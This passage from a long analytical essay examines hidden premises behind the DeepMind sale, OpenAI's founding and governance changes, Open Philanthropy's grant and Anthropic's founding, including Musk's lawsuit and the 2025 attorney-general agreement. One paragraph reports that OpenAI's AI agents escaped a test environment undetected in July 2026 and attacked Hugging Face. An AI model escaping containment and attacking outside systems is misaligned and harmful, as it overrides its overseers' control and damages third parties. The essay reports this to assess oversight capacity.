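# Hidden premises that failed in founding and funding decisions about AI

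## The decisions compared and the idea of a hidden premise

Decisions that a few people made between 2014 and 2021 shaped several of the few companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. In 2014 the founders of DeepMind, a London laboratory, sold it to Google. In 2015 a group including the investor Sam Altman and the entrepreneur Elon Musk founded OpenAI as a nonprofit counterweight to Google. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million for OpenAI in 2017 and took a seat on its board. In 2021 several people who had left OpenAI founded Anthropic to compete with the leading laboratories while taking more care than they did.

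The people who made these decisions worried about what advanced AI might do, and they could explain why their plans would help. Their arguments were mostly short and relied on claims they hadn't written down. A hidden premise is a claim that an argument needs for its conclusion to follow, but that was either unstated or unexamined. Five hidden premises recur across the four decisions. They concern who keeps control of an organisation, whether influence gained through a sale or a grant lasts, how competitors react, whether AI would have advanced just as fast anyway, and whether organisations keep promises that have become a burden.

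### Sequence thinking and cluster thinking

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and later ran Open Philanthropy, described two styles of decision-making in a 2014 GiveWell blog post, *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking*. Sequence thinking relies on a single model of the world. The decision-maker breaks the choice into key questions, takes a best guess at each, and accepts whatever the guesses jointly imply ("A, and B, and C; therefore X"). In cluster thinking, the decision-maker considers several perspectives, some crude ("plans like this one have usually gone badly"), notes which choice each supports, and weighs them against each other. The weight given to an uncertain perspective is limited, however dramatic its conclusion. Karnofsky calls this limit "sandboxing".

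His example is a choice between Charity A, which vaccinates children against rotavirus, and Charity B, which does basic research that might improve the odds of humans eventually settling space. A sequence thinker estimates the lives each would save per dollar and then discounts the estimates. They cut Charity A's estimate by 50% because its costs may be understated and by another 50% for doubts about its competence. They cut Charity B's by 95% because the calculation is so speculative, 75% for doubts about competence, 80% because experts seem to prefer Charity A, and a further 95% because charities like A have the better track record.

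Those discounts leave Charity A with a quarter of its original score and Charity B with one eight-thousandth, so B's penalty is 2,000 times heavier. But B still wins if the value placed on space settlement makes its starting score more than 2,000 times A's, as it does in Karnofsky's example. The cluster thinker looks at the same considerations, including the same calculation, but counts B's high score as one point in B's favour. A's better organisation, expert opinion and the record of similar charities all favour A, and the cluster thinker has some confidence in each of them, so A wins.

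So both styles use arithmetic, but they differ in how much one unreliable number can change the result. Karnofsky's main worry about sequence thinking is that a single missing or badly estimated factor can ruin the whole calculation. He cites the economist Robin Hanson's case for cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of later revival, which consists of ten propositions that Hanson rates at 50 to 80% each. Multiplied together, these give a probability between one in a thousand and one in nine. If Hanson has overlooked an eleventh condition that is very unlikely to hold, even one in a thousand is far too high.

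Overlooking a condition can only make a plan seem more likely to work as intended than it is. Suppose every step that people wrote down is certain, but the plan also depends on five independent conditions that nobody considered, each 80% likely to hold. The plan then has about a one in three chance of working.

Karnofsky still thought the world needed more sequence thinking, even more than it needed cluster thinking, because sequence thinking exposes assumptions to criticism and can reach conclusions that convention would rule out. He recommended it for generating and discussing ideas, and cluster thinking for the final choice among options. But he accepted that a long chain of reasoning can settle the choice when it contains little uncertainty, as in some engineering. He also thought it reasonable to found or fund an organisation on a novel and probably flawed idea, as long as the organisation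 was good at testing and revising its ideas and the bet did not crowd out more promising ones.

Robert Wiblin objected in the comments that a method which caps the weight of any single consideration may fail less often but will fail where the stakes are highest. Karnofsky disagreed, pointing to cases where following a chain of reasoning to its end seems plainly irrational, not just unlucky on average, such as a drunk person who has worked out a persuasive argument for jumping from a height. The exchange left open how to tell such a person from someone who has noticed something important, a difficulty that also affects decisions about AI, which has no close precedent.

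### Finding what an argument leaves out

A single-argument bet is a costly, hard-to-reverse decision that someone justifies mainly by one explicit chain of reasoning. Most people who make such a bet also have other reasons, and some would reject the label. The bet is fragile because little else supports the decision if one link in the chain fails.

To find the hidden premises, write the argument out as numbered steps, grant every one of them, and then ask how the conclusion could still be wrong. Take a nurse who is thinking of buying a flat next to her hospital:

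1. She spends two hours a day travelling to work.
2. From the flat, the journey would take ten minutes.
3. She values the time saved more than the extra cost.

Therefore she should buy the flat.

All three steps may be true. Yet if the hospital moves her ward across the city next year, she will own an expensive flat and have a long journey again. The argument depends on the ward staying where it is and on her staying in the job. Neither assumption appears among the steps, and a more careful estimate of the journey time would not have revealed them.

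The method turns up too many premises unless they are filtered. The nurse is also assuming that the building will not collapse, and she is right not to dwell on it. A premise is worth writing down if it has a fair chance of being false, would overturn the conclusion if it were, and is something she could look into before signing. She could ask the hospital about its plans, and she could also rent for a year so that she would lose little if a premise failed. A cluster thinker might have been just as cautious without naming the premise, just by noticing that the nurse has changed jobs every three years and that two colleagues regret buying near work.

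A premise can be hidden even though someone has said it aloud. OpenAI's beginnings show how. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of messages that came out through a lawsuit and through OpenAI's own blog, includes the note that Altman sent Musk on 25 May 2015. It is only a few lines long and converts easily into steps:

1. It is almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI.
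2. If AI is coming anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first".
3. A new project could attract many of the top 50 or so researchers, with a nonprofit structure so that the technology belongs to the world.

Therefore it would be good to start one.

Even if all of this is true, the conclusion can still fail. The new laboratory has to remain the kind of organisation its founders designed, or "someone other than Google" is no improvement on Google. Google also has to carry on roughly as before, because if it became frightened and worked faster and less carefully, that would cancel some of the gain. Altman's stated premise that advanced AI is "going to happen anyway" covers two claims that the argument needs, that somebody will eventually build it and that a new, well-funded competitor would not make it arrive much sooner. The second can be false even if the first is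 true. Musk replied that evening that the idea was "probably worth a conversation".

### The four decisions

A frontier AI company trains models that are at or near the highest level of capability of their day. Nonprofit control means that a body with no shareholders has the final say over an organisation, including any business it runs. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose.

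**DeepMind's sale to Google (2014).** Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks. Peter Thiel's Founders Fund took 25% of the company for an early investment of $1.85 million, according to Observer's *Google DeepMind’s 3 Founders Are Now Shaping A.I. From Very Different Posts* (2026). Google confirmed the purchase in January 2014 without disclosing a price. *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (AFP, 2014) cited reports of $400 million to $500 million, while *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* (Efrati, 2014) reported more than $500 million. The two figures now in circulation, £400 million and $650 million, are the same sum in different currencies.

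Mint's *Why Demis Hassabis sold DeepMind to Google in 2014* reports, at second hand, Hassabis's later recollection that he sold because of money. He reckoned that keeping up with the technology giants would take about $7 billion, and he was struggling through funding rounds of barely $10 million. The case that selling was safe rested instead on Google's agreement to set up an ethics board to guard against abuse of the technology. Efrati reported this agreement at the time, citing two people familiar with the deal.

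**OpenAI's founding (2015).** Altman and Musk became co-chairs of the new nonprofit, with Ilya Sutskever as research director and Greg Brockman as chief technology officer. In its announcement of 11 December, OpenAI (2015) said its funders had committed $1 billion, of which it expected to spend only a tiny fraction in the next few years. Musk had proposed the $1 billion figure. Three weeks earlier, he had told Brockman that $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google or Facebook were spending, and had offered to cover whatever others did not. According to OpenAI's later account, summarised in Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024), the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

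OpenAI's public reason for its founding was that the world would need a leading research institution able to put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interest. The announcement does not mention Google, so readers in 2015 could weigh the case for a public-spirited laboratory but not the argument about beating Google that Altman had put to Musk. The founders also wanted AI to spread widely. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), which reproduced the text that day, qualifies this goal with the words "as is possible safely", while the version on OpenAI's own site reads "as possible".

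**Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI (2017).** Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) explains why it recommended giving OpenAI $10 million a year for three years, with Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, joining OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy wrote that the case "hinges on" the partnership, above all the chance to help shape OpenAI's approach to safety and governance. It justified the grant's unusual size by saying that transformative AI might arrive within 20 years, and that OpenAI would then probably have far more influence than groups working only on risk. The grant was a large bet on an uncertain outcome, but it partly fits the exception for novel ideas in Karnofsky's 2014 essay, since Open Philanthropy planned informal yearly reviews and a fuller one before any renewal.

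**Anthropic's founding (2021).** Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI and set up Anthropic as a public benefit corporation. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led its first large funding round, which raised $124 million in May 2021. The founders reasoned that serious safety research requires access to the most capable models, and that if others are going to build such models anyway, it is better to have a careful company among the leaders. They explained this reasoning more fully in later years.

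Some of the same people were involved in more than one of the four decisions. Thiel's fund backed DeepMind, and Thiel was among OpenAI's first donors. Dario Amodei was an OpenAI researcher and a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy when it recommended its grant to OpenAI, and he shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Daniela Amodei. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties on its grant page. The overlap is a reason not to treat the four decisions as independent trials, because if they share a premise, that may be because the decision-makers had been talking to one another.

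### Which decision needed which premise

Some of the decisions are easy to match to their hidden premises. DeepMind's founders were giving up ownership, so their safety case had to depend on Google honouring an arrangement. Altman's first sketch of OpenAI, in June 2015, had five people deciding how to use the technology for the good of the world wherever that was not obvious. This is useful only while such a group is in charge.

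Other cases are less clear. Open Philanthropy's grant was small beside Google's budget, but it went to a laboratory whose main work was advancing the state of the art, so justifying it required at least a weak form of the claim that such support barely speeds up AI. The case for a sale to Google also depends on how competitors respond, because an ethics board inside Google protects the public only from Google's AI and is less useful if the purchase prompts others to start rival laboratories.

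In the table, "central" means that the argument fails if the premise is false, "partly" means that it becomes much weaker, and "little" means that it mostly still holds.

| Premise | DeepMind sale (2014) | OpenAI founding (2015) | Open Philanthropy grant (2017) | Anthropic founding (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Control premise:** the founder, or the body set up to govern an organisation, will keep control of it | Little: the founders were selling control | Central: a small board was to decide how to use the technology | Partly: a board seat counts only while the board governs | Central: the founders' caution counts only while they are in charge |
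| **Influence premise:** influence obtained through a sale, investment or grant will survive commercial pressure | Central: the ethics board had to restrain its owner | Little | Central: the partnership was the main benefit | Little |
| **Rival premise:** competitors will not change course in response | Partly: new rivals would fall outside the ethics board's reach | Central: Google had to carry on much as before | Little | Central: other laboratories had to refrain from speeding up |
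| **Replacement premise:** others would have done the same at about the same time, so the decision barely speeds up AI | Partly: Google's money made DeepMind's research faster | Central: AI was "going to happen anyway" | Partly: a modest sum for a leading laboratory | Central: others would build such models regardless |
| **Pledge premise:** an organisation will keep a promise it made to itself when keeping it becomes costly | Little: the promise came from the buyer | Partly: the nonprofit aim had to outlast the need for money | Partly: OpenAI's leaders had to stay committed to safety | Central: care had to survive competition |

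## Expecting to keep control of an organisation one founds: OpenAI

OpenAI's founding argument assumed that founders would keep control of the organisation they started. Musk had offered to cover whatever other donors did not give, and he behaved as though that entitled him to a leading say. The founders as a group expected the nonprofit's board to have the last word on how anyone used the technology. Musk's expectation failed first, while the board still had all its formal powers.

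Control of an AI laboratory has at least five parts: legal authority, money, staff, computing power and information. Legal authority is the right to appoint and dismiss the people in charge and to block their decisions. Funders have power because they can stop paying. Staff have power because a few hundred researchers hold the laboratory's know-how and can resign. Computing power comes from the specialised chips that train and run AI models, which cost so much at the frontier that a laboratory usually depends on one or two suppliers. People with legal authority need information to know when to use it, and part-time directors get most of theirs from the managers they supervise.

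One person or body can hold all five in a young organisation. As it grows, they tend to be split among different people or bodies, and legal authority then works only as far as the others cooperate. Suppose a family trust owns a restaurant and has the right to dismiss the chef, but the chef's brother owns the building and the cooks would follow the chef to a new restaurant. The trust can still dismiss him, but doing so would leave it without a kitchen or cooks.

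### Musk's money and the 2017 dispute

Musk's power in OpenAI's early years came mostly from money. He and Altman were co-chairs of the board, so his legal authority was no greater than Altman's. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) puts his donations at $38 million, Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* (2025) at more than $44 million, and his own lawyer, according to Fortune (2025), at about $45 million up to 2018. Even the highest figure is less than a twentieth of the $1 billion OpenAI announced, and at most a third of what the nonprofit raised. But OpenAI had almost no income besides donations, so a donor of that size could cause a crisis by stopping.

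In 2017 OpenAI's leaders concluded that they would need billions of dollars for computing power, more than they could hope to raise in donations. According to OpenAI's later account, they and Musk agreed that the next step was a for-profit company, which could sell shares. Musk asked for a majority of the equity, initial control of the board and to be chief executive. In an email that September he wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly as the board grew to 12 or more people.

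Sutskever and Brockman refused Musk's terms. In an email on 20 September 2017, they told him that the terms gave him a path to absolute control over artificial general intelligence (AGI). He had said he did not want such control, but they wrote that his conduct in the negotiations had shown how much it mattered to him. They also questioned Altman's motives, asking why the title of chief executive was so important to him. Musk replied that they should either start something of their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit, and that he would stop funding it until they committed to staying.

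Early in 2018 Musk proposed folding OpenAI into Tesla. The others rejected that too, and he left the board in February. IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* dates his whole bid for control to early 2018, but the emails show that the argument over equity and the board had peaked months earlier. The two sides still disagree about why he stopped funding OpenAI. Musk says he was responding to deceptive conduct, while Altman testified in 2026 that Musk had abandoned OpenAI and put it in a very difficult position.

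The refusal followed from OpenAI's founding argument. Altman told the court that the founders did not want any one person to control AGI, however good their intentions. They had objected in 2015 to Google having that control, and in 2017 Sutskever and Brockman made the same objection to Musk. A founder who helps set up an organisation on the principle that nobody should own it has little reason to expect to own it later. In that sense the nonprofit's design worked as the founders had intended, though to Musk's disadvantage.

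Musk also had nothing in writing giving him a say once he left. An investor who puts $38 million into a young company usually gets shares and votes, and often a right to block a sale or a change of structure. A donor gets none of these unless he bargains for them. In a 2025 hearing, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the federal judge in his later lawsuit, asked why he had given so much without a written contract. His lawyer replied that Musk and Altman's relationship was "built on trust". Three days after her first ruling, Fortune (2025) quoted a comment that a donor without a binding contract cannot stop a nonprofit from converting into a business.

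Musk could now put pressure on OpenAI only by threatening to withhold future gifts, and this worked for a while. The for-profit plan stopped, and Altman wrote that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. But the threat depended on OpenAI having few other sources of money. Other donors covered its costs after Musk stopped paying, and a year later it found a way to take money from investors without him.

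### The 2019 company and Microsoft's money

In March 2019 OpenAI created a company that could raise money from investors while the nonprofit stayed in charge of it. The design had three main features:

- The nonprofit's board governed the company through a general partner, the entity with legal power to manage a partnership, which the nonprofit controlled.
- Investors and employees could make money, but only up to a limit. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and anything above the limits would go to the nonprofit.
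- Only a minority of the directors could have a financial stake in the company, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019 and much more in later years, without taking a seat on its board. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology did not cover AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had achieved AGI.

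On paper the nonprofit had given up nothing that mattered to its mission, but it had started to lose other parts of its control. Most of the staff now worked for the company, and their pay included a share of its future profits, so a decision that lowered the company's value would cost them money. Microsoft supplied the computing power. The nonprofit shrank to almost nothing as an organisation. Its tax filings list $51 million in expenses for 2018 and $3.3 million for 2019, according to WTOP's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026), and in 2024 it received $4,433 in contributions. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, warned that these forms are a poor measure of how far OpenAI was pursuing its charitable purpose, because that purpose also covers what the company builds. This is a fair point about the mission, but the figures still show that, outside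 the company, the nonprofit had barely any money and few people of its own.

Defenders of the 2019 arrangement can reply that the alternative was worse. OpenAI's lawyers argued at the 2026 trial that the organisation had to change its structure to compete with Google DeepMind in an expensive race (The Decoder, 2026). Full control by the nonprofit would have meant little if the laboratory could not afford to train leading models. If that is right, the founders could only choose between losing relevance and depending on outside money. The argument also means that the original plan, in which a charity builds AGI on donations and answers to nobody, was unworkable whoever sat on the board.

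### The board's removal of Altman in November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board used its legal authority to dismiss Altman as chief executive. Four of its six directors made the decision: Sutskever, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned the same day. The board gave hardly any explanation beyond saying that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it.

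Over the weekend investors pressed for Altman's return, and Microsoft offered to hire him and anyone who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, signed it too. Microsoft already had a licence to OpenAI's technology and ran the machines that trained it, so the staff could have carried on most of their work there. The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, and no court or shareholder overruled them, but standing by the decision would have left them in charge of a laboratory with almost no researchers.

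Altman returned after four days. Most of the directors who had removed him left the board, but D'Angelo stayed. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) notes that an outside review commissioned by the new board attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI safety. According to OpenAI's summary of the review, the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

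The board's complaint about candour concerned how much it was told. Toner said in 2024 that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. A board in that position has trouble judging when to step in, and even more trouble explaining its decision to staff who know more about the company than it does.

The four directors failed partly because of how they went about it. They had no lasting replacement ready, did not warn Microsoft in good time and never gave the staff an explanation that might have persuaded them. A better-prepared board might have succeeded, but the structure made the task very hard. Employees were about to take part in a share sale that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, so many stood to lose a great deal of money if the company fell apart. A board that can win only by convincing people with so much at stake has weaker control than the founders had described.

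The directors could still use their authority to bargain. Altman returned without his board seat, which he did not regain until March 2024, and accepted the outside review. Above all, the bargain settled who would choose future directors. The board of a nonprofit with no members usually picks its own successors, so the people who took over in November 2023 chose the directors who came after them. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair as part of that settlement and still chairs the nonprofit.

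### The 2025 agreement with two attorneys general

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end its nonprofit's control of the company. The company would become a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit would receive a minority of its shares and spend its money on charitable work. The plan could go ahead only if the attorneys general of Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, and California, where it is based, did not object. Both are responsible for making sure that a charity's assets keep serving its stated purpose. The nonprofit's purpose was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, so a sale of control on ordinary commercial terms could be challenged.

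OpenAI withdrew the proposal in May 2025, and the final arrangement took effect on 28 October. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, owns about 26% of the company, a stake that OpenAI valued at about $130 billion at the time. It also has a warrant, which gives it the right to more shares if the company's value rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Microsoft owns slightly more of the company, about 27%. The Foundation's power comes from a separate class of shares that lets it appoint and remove the company's directors without the other owners' agreement.

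The California attorney general, Rob Bonta, set his conditions in a memorandum that OpenAI signed, and Delaware's, Kathleen Jennings, set hers in a statement that she did not object. The main conditions are these:

- The Foundation can appoint and remove every director of the company.
- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must put the mission ahead of shareholders' financial interests.
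- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can demand changes to safety procedures, and can halt the release of a model even if the model meets the company's own standards.
- Within a year, the Foundation had to have a second director who does not also sit on the company's board.
- The attorneys general meet the Foundation's board twice a year and senior staff four times a year, and OpenAI must give them 21 days' notice of changes that could weaken their oversight.

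If OpenAI breaks these terms, the attorneys general can sue under an explicit agreement. Before 2025, they would have had to argue about what a general charitable purpose required.

In return, the nonprofit gave up its claim to profits above the caps and to AGI, which the old arrangement had excluded from Microsoft's licence. The company can now sell AGI like any other product, and Microsoft has rights to OpenAI's technology until 2032, even after AGI is reached.

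| | Nonprofit (2015) | Capped-profit company (2019) | Public benefit corporation (since October 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who chooses the people in charge** | The nonprofit's board | The nonprofit's board, through the general partner | The Foundation, which appoints and removes every director |
| **What backers can earn** | Nothing, as they are donors | A capped return, 100 times the investment for the first investors | An uncapped return on ordinary shares |
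| **What the nonprofit owns** | The whole laboratory | Any profit above the caps | About 26%, plus a warrant |
| **What happens to AGI** | The nonprofit decides | It stays outside Microsoft's licence | The company can sell it, and Microsoft has rights until 2032 |

The 2025 agreement left the nonprofit with much more control than the December 2024 plan, which would have made the Foundation a rich charity with little say. But compared with what donors heard in 2015, the nonprofit lost a great deal, above all its claim on AGI. The founders had in mind a nonprofit that would use its powers against the company's wishes, and neither comparison shows whether the Foundation would do so.

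The agreement also shows that the state officials were able to defend the nonprofit's position when others were not. They had the legal right to object and no financial stake in the company, and they got terms that nobody inside OpenAI had obtained. The directors had negotiated the December 2024 plan, and Musk's request for a court order to block the conversion failed in March 2025. Campaigners could write letters and hire experts but could not compel anyone.

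### Musk's lawsuit and the May 2026 verdict

Musk first sued OpenAI in February 2024, dropped the case in June and filed a new one in federal court that August. He claimed that Altman and Brockman had turned a charity into a business for their own benefit. The most important legal question was whether his gifts had created a charitable trust, which is a legally enforceable duty to use the money for a particular purpose.

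In March 2025 Gonzalez Rogers called the question a "toss-up". She found the early emails highly suggestive, but not enough on their own for her to stop the conversion. In January 2026 she sent the claim to trial. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*, Musk said he had made his gifts on the terms that OpenAI would publish its work openly and remain a nonprofit.

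The written record contains evidence for and against each side. In private notes from November 2017, Brockman worried that telling Musk they were committed to the nonprofit would prove to be a lie if they changed the structure three months later. But Musk had negotiated for a majority stake in a for-profit version that same year. And when Sutskever wrote in January 2016 that OpenAI would share less of its science as it came closer to building AI, Musk agreed in one word, which is hard to reconcile with a firm condition that everything be open. OpenAI's lawyers argued that the donations had come without conditions.

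The trial lasted three weeks. Toner and McCauley gave evidence about Altman's 2023 dismissal, and Musk's lawyers used it to attack Altman's credibility. Brockman disclosed that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion. Musk asked the court to direct damages to OpenAI's charitable arm, remove Altman from the board and undo the for-profit structure. Goldman (2026) reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that Musk was asking for $150 billion.

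On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors found, after less than two hours, that Musk had sued too late to claim either breach of charitable trust or unjust enrichment by the defendants. The instructions on the verdict form were to skip the questions about whether OpenAI had done anything wrong in that case, so the jurors did not decide whether his gifts had created a trust, whether Altman and Brockman had broken it, or whether Microsoft had helped them.

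The case concerned events from 2015 onwards, but under a three-year limit, a claim filed in August 2024 could not rest on harm from before August 2021. The cut-off dates for two other counts were in November 2021 and August 2022. The jurors found that any harm to Musk had come before the cut-off dates. The for-profit company had been public knowledge since March 2019.

The jury was advisory, so the decision belonged to Judge Gonzalez Rogers. She adopted the verdict, saying that substantial evidence supported it and that she had been ready to dismiss the claims on the spot. She also dismissed the claim against Microsoft. Musk called the result a technicality. The court has not approved OpenAI's conversion, but nobody has shown that Musk was right about it.

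Musk said immediately that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. He could not yet do so because the trial covered only part of the case and his antitrust claims are still open. On 19 May his lawyers asked the judge to enter a separate final judgment on the claims she had dismissed, which federal rules allow if there is no good reason to wait. *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language law-firm article on Mondaq, reports that by 10 August 2026 she had not done so and Musk had not filed a notice of appeal. In late November Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) still mentioned only his intention to appeal. The Ninth Circuit appeal that IBTimes Australia describes is from a different case, in which Musk's company xAI accuses OpenAI of taking trade secrets.

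If Musk does appeal, he will have difficulty. Gonzalez Rogers pointed out that the date by which he should have sued is a question of fact, and appeals courts are reluctant to reopen those. His best hope may be the unusual use of an advisory jury. A law professor quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026) said that an advisory verdict technically has no standing with a higher court, so the judge's own findings are what would count. A settlement is also possible. MLex (2026) reported that on 1 July the judge appointed a mediator for every claim without a final judgment.

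For Musk, the premise that a founder keeps control had failed by February 2018, and no court could have restored his control, since even a complete victory would have sent the money to a charity he does not run. One defence of his position is that he never relied on the premise. On his account, he wanted OpenAI to stay a charity and did not need to control it himself. OpenAI says he sued because he could not have sole control. His demands in 2017 suggest that by then he knew he did not control the charity and no longer trusted others with it. Yet between 2015 and 2017 he gave tens of millions of dollars to an organisation whose direction he could not enforce, and he seems to have felt no need for a contract.

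### Whether the nonprofit controls the company

The nonprofit's case is harder to judge, because it still has legal powers that Musk never had. OpenAI says the Foundation controls the company, which is legally correct. Critics object to who holds those powers. In October 2026 the *OpenAI Report Card*, an assessment by campaigners who had been pressing Bonta over the agreement, counted 11 directors on the Foundation's board, nine of whom also sat on the company's board. Altman is one of the nine, and Taylor chairs both boards.

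The overlap between the two boards weakens the Foundation's most important power, its right to dismiss the company's directors. That right restrains directors when other people hold it, but nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. If the Foundation wanted to remove the company's directors for putting profit before safety, those nine would be voting on their own dismissal or that of colleagues they work with every month. The other two could object but could not carry a vote.

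OpenAI's defenders have some good arguments for its overlapping boards, which are common where one organisation owns another. Before 2025 the nonprofit's directors governed the company directly, so the nonprofit has not lost an earlier separation. Shared directors also know what is happening in the company, which the board of 2023 apparently did not. On safety, the agreement binds the company's directors to the mission, so in principle a shared director should reach the same decision on either board.

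Unlike in the earlier arrangement, the nine also have duties to the company's shareholders on every question other than safety, and someone must decide which questions count as safety. The timing of a release, the size of a computing contract and the pace of hiring can affect both safety and profit. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit tax law, told Stokel-Walker that the 2025 settlement gives stronger protection than the earlier proposals. But with so many shared directors, she added, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

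Personal holdings add to the problem. The *Report Card* says that evidence from Musk's trial exposed a pattern of self-dealing. About two months after the memorandum, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo own shares. Altman also has a stake of about $1.7 billion in Helion, a fusion company with which OpenAI has discussed buying power. The Foundation, which ought to check such deals, therefore relies partly on people who gain from them, though this doesn't prove that the Cerebras contract was bad for OpenAI.

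The Safety and Security Committee is where the nonprofit's control could matter most. When the agreement took effect, the committee had four part-time members and no permanent staff. All but its chair, Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, were also directors of the company. Normally, the chief executive or someone he designates decides on releases, after a group of employees assesses the risk and recommends safeguards under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal rules for dangerous capabilities. To change a release decision, the committee has to notice a problem and overrule it.

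The committee would need good information to do that, and OpenAI's record in 2026 gives reason to doubt it would get it. In July a group of the company's AI agents got out of a test environment undetected and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. If the company's own staff missed the escape, four part-time directors had little chance of catching it. The *Report Card* adds that OpenAI had dissolved four safety teams in about two years, including, shortly before the attack, the one responsible for preparedness. Bonta's office has opened an investigation into the incident, so state officials still have some hold on the company whether or not the committee uses its powers.

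On 9 September 2026 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board. He once led an OpenAI team that worked on making language models do what their developers intend, later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies the same problem, and then worked on AI safety for the US government. He votes on the Foundation's board and is a non-voting observer on the company's board. His appointment met the condition for a second separate director about six weeks before the deadline. The *Report Card* calls this the bare minimum and suggests that OpenAI timed the appointment for publicity after the Hugging Face attack.

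That criticism of the timing may be right, but it may overlook what he could add. Few people are better able to tell whether a safety assessment is sound, and as an observer he can hear what the company's directors hear. He brings the Foundation information and expertise, which the board of 2023 lacked, but he adds only one vote in 11. Two months earlier the Foundation had appointed two bankers, David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the custody bank BNY, to both boards. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, read those appointments as preparation for selling shares to the public, perhaps in 2027.

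By December 2026 the Foundation had become the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets. It held about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to a tax filing obtained by the New York Times and quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). About $140.2 billion of that was equity in the company, and the other $26.8 billion was rights to further shares. It had started 2025 with about $14 million. It gave away about $41 million that year, then approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million of that, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report on the same filing.

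The nonprofit has recovered some of what it lost in 2019. It can pay for its own experts and lawyers, and it has begun to hire. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) lists a finance chief and a head of health research, who came from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Others came from inside OpenAI. Co-founder Wojciech Zaremba leads the work on making society more resilient to AI, and a former OpenAI vice-president heads the work with civil society. These hires are mostly for giving money away. The committee has the harder job of checking the company, and it needs different staff to do that.

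Almost all of the Foundation's wealth is a stake in the company it is supposed to restrain. If the committee halted a major release and the company's value fell by a tenth, the Foundation would lose about $14 billion on paper, several hundred times what it gave away in 2025. Its directors could reasonably believe that the money would do more good than the delay. In 2015 the founders had tried to avoid this conflict of interest by creating a laboratory that nobody owned.

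The nonprofit has therefore kept legal control of OpenAI, but most of the directors behind its one serious attempt to use that control lost their seats. The 2025 agreement makes a second attempt easier to defend in court, and the attorneys general would have grounds to support it. The agreement does less to prevent resistance from staff and Microsoft, which defeated the first attempt. If OpenAI goes public, new shareholders will not be able to vote out the directors the Foundation chooses, but they could still sell their shares, and a fall in the share price would reduce the employees' savings and the Foundation's endowment.

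## Expecting influence to survive a sale or a grant: DeepMind and Open Philanthropy

OpenAI's directors had the authority to decide but found it hard to use. DeepMind's founders and Open Philanthropy began with only influence. They could advise, object or attach conditions, but somebody else would make the decisions. The founders hoped to keep some influence over their technology when they sold DeepMind to Google in 2014, and Open Philanthropy gained some over OpenAI with its 2017 grant. Both assumed that their influence would last as long as they needed it, even if the other side came under commercial pressure to ignore them.

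How long influence lasts depends mostly on who can enforce it. A farmer who sells a field to a developer might ask him to spare an old oak. If the deed includes this as a covenant, it can bind later owners too, and a court can enforce it. If the developer only promises, the farmer can complain when the felling starts, but he has already sold the field. His position is even weaker if the developer has retired and his successor doesn't know about the promise.

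### The argument for selling DeepMind

By late 2012 Peter Thiel had decided against putting more money into DeepMind, because he thought the company had become too expensive and too mainstream. That detail comes from an online *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 history of DeepMind. Hassabis had no great wish to join Google, but he disliked the time and effort that fundraising took and resigned himself to giving up a good deal of control. The case for the sale, put into steps, went roughly like this:

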